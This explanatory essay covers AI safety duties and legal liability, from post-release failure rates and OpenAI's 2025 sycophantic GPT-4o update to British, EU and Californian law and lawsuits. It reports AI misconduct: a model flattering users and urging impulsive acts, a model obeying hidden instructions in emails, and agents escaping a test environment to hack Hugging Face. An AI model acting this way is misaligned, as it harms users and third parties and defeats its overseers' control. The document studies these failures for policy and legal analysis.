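A new tool can make an old failure more harmful without making it more frequent. For example, a model that follows a hidden instruction in an email can do far more damage once it can make payments. The developer then has to estimate the harm again, even if its old failure rate is still correct.

Incidents after release can show that the failure rate measured in testing was too low. Suppose a developer saw no failures in 300,000 independent trials and claimed a rate below 1 in 100,000, but users then reported 30 genuine failures in the first million conversations after release. The claimed rate would produce about ten at most, and 30 would almost never happen by chance. The real rate is probably even higher than 30 in a million, because users don't report every failure.

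The developer should therefore write down in advance how many confirmed failures would make it restrict or withdraw the model. If it waits until the reports arrive, it will be choosing the number when it stands to lose money from a restriction. A fixed review date also helps, because some changes are too gradual to count as an event.

### OpenAI's over-flattering update

An update to the model should also trigger a review, even if the developer expects its effects to be small. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people used ChatGPT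 each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this reward could favour flattery. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

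Before the release, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Its standard tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were worried about its tone and style, though they did not specifically report sycophancy.
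- Researchers at the company were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but released it because the trial users had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". The user trial was particularly poor evidence here because many users enjoy flattery, so a trial that counts approval can score a sycophantic model higher than an honest one.

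OpenAI could have investigated the testers' doubts with little effort, even though they did not prove that the model was harmful. The previous version was still working, so a delay of a week or two would have done users little harm. In that time the company could have written a few hundred prompts in which a user proposes a bad idea, and compared how often the two versions praised it.

OpenAI reacted quickly once the update was in use. It watched early feedback for two days and by Sunday, 27 April, had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Having the old version available was a valuable safeguard, because OpenAI could withdraw the new one without shutting down the service.

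OpenAI then promised to consider blocking a release over sycophancy and other behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception. It would base these decisions on testers' judgement or indirect measurements, even when user trials looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. These changes address the actual mistake, which was to let favourable metrics outweigh an unmeasured warning. But OpenAI did not say how much sycophancy would block a release, so outsiders can't check whether it keeps the promise.

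By August 2025, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy directly. Its system card for GPT-5 reports a test on a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and might provoke a bad answer. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training, so a better result on a similar test was to be expected.

An early measurement in real use is stronger evidence. Sycophancy had fallen by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying ones. As with its figures on mental health, OpenAI published the size of the fall but not the rate before or after it. Outsiders can run their own tests with Petri, Anthropic's free auditing tool, which scores sycophancy among other behaviours.

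## What meeting the duty permits, and who answers for the remaining harm

Suppose an AI developer has adopted every safeguard that the British test requires, and its chatbot still tells a few people a year to take a fatal dose of medicine. Whether the developer may keep selling the chatbot, whether a court can punish it, and whether it owes the families compensation are separate legal questions. Proof that the developer minimized the failure may settle the first two in its favour, but it may still owe compensation.

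### Permission, punishment and compensation

Permission to operate depends on future risk. Most British employers need no safety licence and may operate as long as they do everything reasonably practicable and the risk is not intolerable. An HSE inspector can still stop work that risks serious injury without first proving that the employer broke the law.

In a prosecution, the court judges what the employer has already done. The offence is exposing people to a risk, so the court can convict even if nobody got hurt. It can also acquit after a death if the employer could not reasonably have done more. In a 2007 ruling quoted in Solicitors Journal's *Reasonable practicability*, the European Court of Justice described the British wording "so far as is reasonably practicable" as a clause about employers' criminal liability.

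Compensation is about who should bear a loss, and a company can owe it without having done anything wrong. If a forklift driver carelessly hits a colleague, the employer normally has to compensate the colleague, even if its training and supervision were as good as they could reasonably be. Britain licenses nuclear power stations but makes their operators pay for radiation injuries, up to a cap, even if they were careful.

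It makes sense to keep compensation separate. In the earlier example with three safeguards, a developer that adopted A and B but declined C still caused 100 failures and $500,000 of harm a month. If it owes no compensation, the victims bear that loss, and the developer has little reason to look for a cheaper version of C. If it has to pay, it saves money by adopting any version that halves the failures for less than $250,000 a month.

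Compensation can't replace the duty to minimize, though. A company that only wanted to save money would never spend more on a safeguard than the damages it expected to avoid, while the British test can require it to spend several times as much. Many victims also never sue, so the damages a company expects to pay are usually less than the harm it does.

American courts generally treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof, though Congress can change this. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected the claim of a patient whose balloon catheter had burst during surgery. The federal regulator had approved the catheter, and Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements for medical devices. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost an arm after an injection keep her damages. The same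 regulator had approved the drug's warning label, but Congress had not set a similar bar for drugs. If Congress ever requires federal approval for AI models, victims' right to sue may depend on whether the law also bars states from adding their own requirements.

### Who must prove that enough was done

Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, an employer prosecuted in Britain must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Defence of reasonable practicability*, the prosecution first has to prove only that a state of affairs at work created a risk of injury, and doesn't need to identify specific breaches. The employer must then show that it probably did enough.

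In 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. According to Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament, the minister Harold Walker refused. He pointed out that defendants would already have considered which precautions were practicable, because the Act required them to.

One objection to section 40 is that criminal courts normally presume the accused innocent. CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions* describes a Crown Court ruling that would have softened the section by requiring an employer only to present enough evidence to raise the issue. Other Crown Court decisions conflicted with that ruling until December 2002, when the Court of Appeal appeared to settle the matter in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, according to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*. LRB Consulting's *Section 40 is not your friend*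 reports that the section survived the challenge. The objection is stronger now because Parliament made many more of these offences punishable by prison in 2008.

Walker's reason for the rule still holds, and it fits AI developers particularly well. A developer knows which safeguards it tested, what they cost and why it declined them, while a prosecutor would have to reconstruct all this from outside. A developer could use a complete record of its options as its defence, but without one it would be in the same position as the Coal Board in *Edwards*.

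### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will soon make it easier for injured people to get compensation for harm caused by software. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. Free open-source software is exempt unless somebody supplies it in the course of business.

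The injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A developer can therefore take every reasonable precaution and still have to pay compensation.

Few people could prove a defect inside a language model without help. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court also presumes a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect is likely. Following safety rules protects the company only if the rules themselves made the product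 defective.

The company has a defence if it can prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect when the product went on the market or while the company still controlled it. In 1997, the European Court of Justice interpreted a similar defence in the previous directive strictly, judging companies against the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time rather than what they or their competitors knew. EU countries can exclude the defence under certain conditions.

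This defence covers unknown defects, but probably not known ones that nobody can repair. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of that time had no way to screen for it. The English High Court, applying the previous directive, held that the defence did not apply because the risk was known, and that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood. OpenAI has published work on both prompt injection and invented answers, so it could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered these failures.

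A developer's better argument is that an occasional error is not a defect. People may not be entitled to expect a chatbot that never makes mistakes, particularly if it carries a warning about them. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), which concerned a broken hip implant, another English judge disagreed with part of the blood ruling. He held that a court may consider a product's benefits and how easily its maker could have reduced the risk. Under that approach, evidence that a developer minimized the failure would help its case but would not guarantee that it won.

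The directive also makes companies responsible for defects that their updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. But it covers only some kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It would not compensate a voter who missed an election because of a chatbot's answer.

### California's suit against OpenAI

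No American court has yet decided how much care the developer of an advanced AI model owes the public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 because its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring "necessary to adequately protect the public". It does not use the language of minimizing. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and OpenAI's safety assurances misleading. Its claims rest on California's unfair business practices law and on *public nuisance*, a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares.

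California's courts decide whether an interference is unreasonable by weighing the gravity of the harm against the social value of the conduct. This approach is closer to Learned Hand's formula than to the British test, and the state has to prove its case.

The complaint also alleges that when OpenAI trains and experiments with new models, it deliberately omits or removes some of the safeguards its released models have. If so, OpenAI can't argue that those safeguards were unavailable. It could argue that it has to switch some of them off to measure what a model can do, but then it would need a more secure place to test. California also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How much this helps the state depends on how many of those cases came before the attack.

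OpenAI first defended itself publicly by saying that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also quotes the company as saying it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Neither point rebuts the main allegation. Most of the tug owners' competitors had no radios either, and improvements made after an accident don't show that the earlier precautions were adequate.

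The case has just begun. California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those the state considers unlawful.

### The nonprofits' suit

Four nonprofits went further on 12 November 2026, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They rely on the same two areas of law as California. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the nonprofits call unlawful, including AI that improves itself and the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control.

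Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm and no reliable method of controlling their systems. The nonprofits do not ask whether the companies have added enough safeguards. If a court accepted their allegations, a developer could not continue merely because it had done everything reasonably practicable.

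Most industries may leave some risk in place, though British ones must keep it below HSE's limit for intolerable risk. The complaint's further objection, that "no other industry is allowed" to treat its development of unsafe products as inevitable, is therefore only half right.

The nonprofits' best evidence that AI exceeds such a limit comes from the companies' own leaders. They cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. If that meant everyone's death within the next century, the risk would average about 1 in 350 a year, nearly 30 times HSE's limit for the public. But Amodei did not define the outcome that narrowly. His figure is also a personal judgement about AI as a whole, so it does not show how much risk any one company adds.

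The nonprofits also face a procedural problem, because a private party can sue under California's unfair competition law only if it has lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation may meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter the practice it is challenging, so the nonprofits will probably need to show something similar.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. By 13 November, no defendant had filed an answer and no court had ruled. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit that accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A developer could therefore be sued both for continuing AI development and for agreeing with its rivals to slow it.

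States have made similar requests. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued in October. According to Claims Journal, they want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A duty to "ensure" this would be closer to the Delaney Clause than to any duty to minimize.

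The eight states' main charge against OpenAI is that it made unfounded claims that its products were safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). This charge doesn't depend on a standard of care, so a company that took reasonable care can still lose if it promised more safety than it delivered. Publishing accurate failure rates, including unflattering ones, gives some protection against such claims.

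### Chatbots and suicide

The cases closest to ordinary product liability come from families who say ChatGPT contributed to a relative's death. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, are suing OpenAI for negligence and under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists their main claims as defective design and failure to warn.

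Like section 40, California's test for a defective design can shift the burden of proof to the defendant. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a person shows that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury can consider how likely and serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what it would have cost. A developer's record of rejected safeguards could be decisive evidence for or against it. But a court must first accept that a chatbot is a product, and the family must still prove that the design caused the death.

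OpenAI's defence in the Raine case focuses on causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot. The referrals show that a safeguard existed and often worked, but whether it was adequate also depends on the chatbot's other replies and on whether OpenAI could have ended or escalated the conversation.

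Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI instead argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A California law in force since January 2026 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the company can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

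None of these cases has produced a ruling on how safe a chatbot must be. In February 2026 a San Francisco court combined twelve suits against OpenAI into one proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is "unreasonably dangerous". Lawyers filed more suits in October and expect them to join the same proceeding. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the families were still finding out whether they could hold the company legally responsible.

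In an earlier case, a federal court in Florida ruled in May 2025 that design-defect and warning claims against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, could go ahead. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the parties settled before the court decided whether those claims were right. Settlements can compensate families sooner, but they leave other developers with no standard to follow.

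### When it is right to impose a risk

A court can make a company pay for harm, but that does not show the company was entitled to expose people to the risk. People who use a chatbot have at least chosen to use it, although they may not know how often it fails, while the owner of a website that an escaped agent attacks has made no such choice. California raises this objection in its complaint, arguing that people who rely on internet-connected computers should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' "unsafe experiments".

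van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, published in October, ask when society should tolerate such risks. Their subject is robots that go on learning after their release, but most of the argument applies to other AI systems. They argue that nobody can align a robot fully with human values. People disagree about who should choose the values and which ones to include, values change, and engineers may be unable to encode them in all their complexity. Some incidents will therefore happen whatever the designers do.

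It might seem to follow that designers only have to align a robot as closely as they can. Van Lier and colleagues reject this, because even a very closely aligned robot could learn to do something intolerable. In their view, a developer that has used every available method has not yet shown that the remaining risk is acceptable. The risk must also meet three conditions:

- It must be *limited*. There must be credible limits to the harm, considering how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are, whether they could recover, and whether small harms could add up.
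- It must be *justified*. The developer must be able to defend the risk publicly, including who bears it, who had the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress. A product's popularity is not enough, because people may lack information or alternatives.
- It must be *modifiable*, meaning that people can revise the judgement. A playground slide that was safe when a town built it may burn children in hotter summers.

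They recommend introducing robots in stages, first testing what a robot can do and where it is suitable, then trying it in public settings before allowing it into private ones. Developers should stop or change their approach if they can no longer limit or justify the risk.

The conditions would rule out some releases that a duty to minimize allows. A developer that lets anyone download a dangerous model cannot recall the copies, so it would struggle to meet the third condition even if it had added every possible safeguard before release. However, van Lier and colleagues do not specify how much harm counts as limited or who decides whether a justification succeeds. They point out that the EU's AI Act does not define "acceptable", but their account leaves much of the same gap. They also write that a low probability does not make an irreversible harm acceptable, which, read literally, would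 forbid the playground because a child can die in a fall.

The *cost-benefit view* permits a risk if its total benefits exceed its total expected harm. In the version economists usually apply, the winners must gain enough that they could compensate the losers, but they don't have to do so. The best argument for this view is that it also counts the people whom caution would harm. If a model would help doctors save 1,000 lives a year, more people will die if it is delayed, even though nobody can name them. The view's main weakness is that it can allow a company to endanger a few people for small gains to millions of others.

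The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts instead from each person's right not to be put at risk by others. An absolute right would forbid driving, because every driver endangers pedestrians. Hansson therefore holds that other considerations can override the right. He considers a risk acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed, not just society as a whole. Pedestrians, for example, accept some danger from cars, and in return they can drive or take a bus, and ambulances can reach them.

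A rare but grave failure shows how far these views differ. Suppose a model is worth $5 billion a year to its users, and its developer has adopted every safeguard whose cost was not grossly disproportionate. Each year there is still a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model helps someone carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people, most of whom have never used it. That is ten expected deaths a year, or $100 million of harm at $10 million per death.

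The cost-benefit view permits the release because the benefits are 50 times the expected harm. It would treat ten separate deaths a year from wrong doses the same way.

Under Hansson's account, the $5 billion is not enough to decide whether the risk is justified. The developer would have to show that the people at risk also gain from the model, or from a fair exchange of risks that includes it. It might succeed if the model also led to vaccines that everyone could get. It would find it much harder to justify endangering people in a country where nobody can use the model. If the developer has told users about the danger, the deaths from wrong doses are easier to defend, because the people at risk are mostly users who get the benefits.

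The release as it stands would not be allowed under Van Lier and colleagues' conditions, because nothing limits the harm once an attack begins. The developer would have to restrict who can use the model, remove the dangerous capability, or not deploy it. The wrong doses might be acceptable, since the developer can detect them, correct the model and compensate the families. The risk of an attack would also exceed HSE's limit on societal risk, because an attack is about 1,000 times as likely as the limit allows for an accident with 10,000 deaths.

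No developer can yet measure the probability of an attack well enough to tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10. A defender of the cost-benefit view could reply that these stricter rules would sacrifice $5 billion a year to prevent $100 million of expected harm, but that reply assumes the chance is known to be 1 in 1,000. If it is 1 in 10, the expected harm is $10 billion and the release fails the cost-benefit test too.

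Compensation would not solve the problem either. The nonprofits' complaint quotes a warning from Anthropic's own securities filing about the scale of harm from a catastrophic AI incident, which the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover. A developer can promise to pay the families of people who die from a wrong dose, but it can't credibly promise to pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it and its insurers. Somebody other than the developer therefore has to decide beforehand whether to allow that risk.
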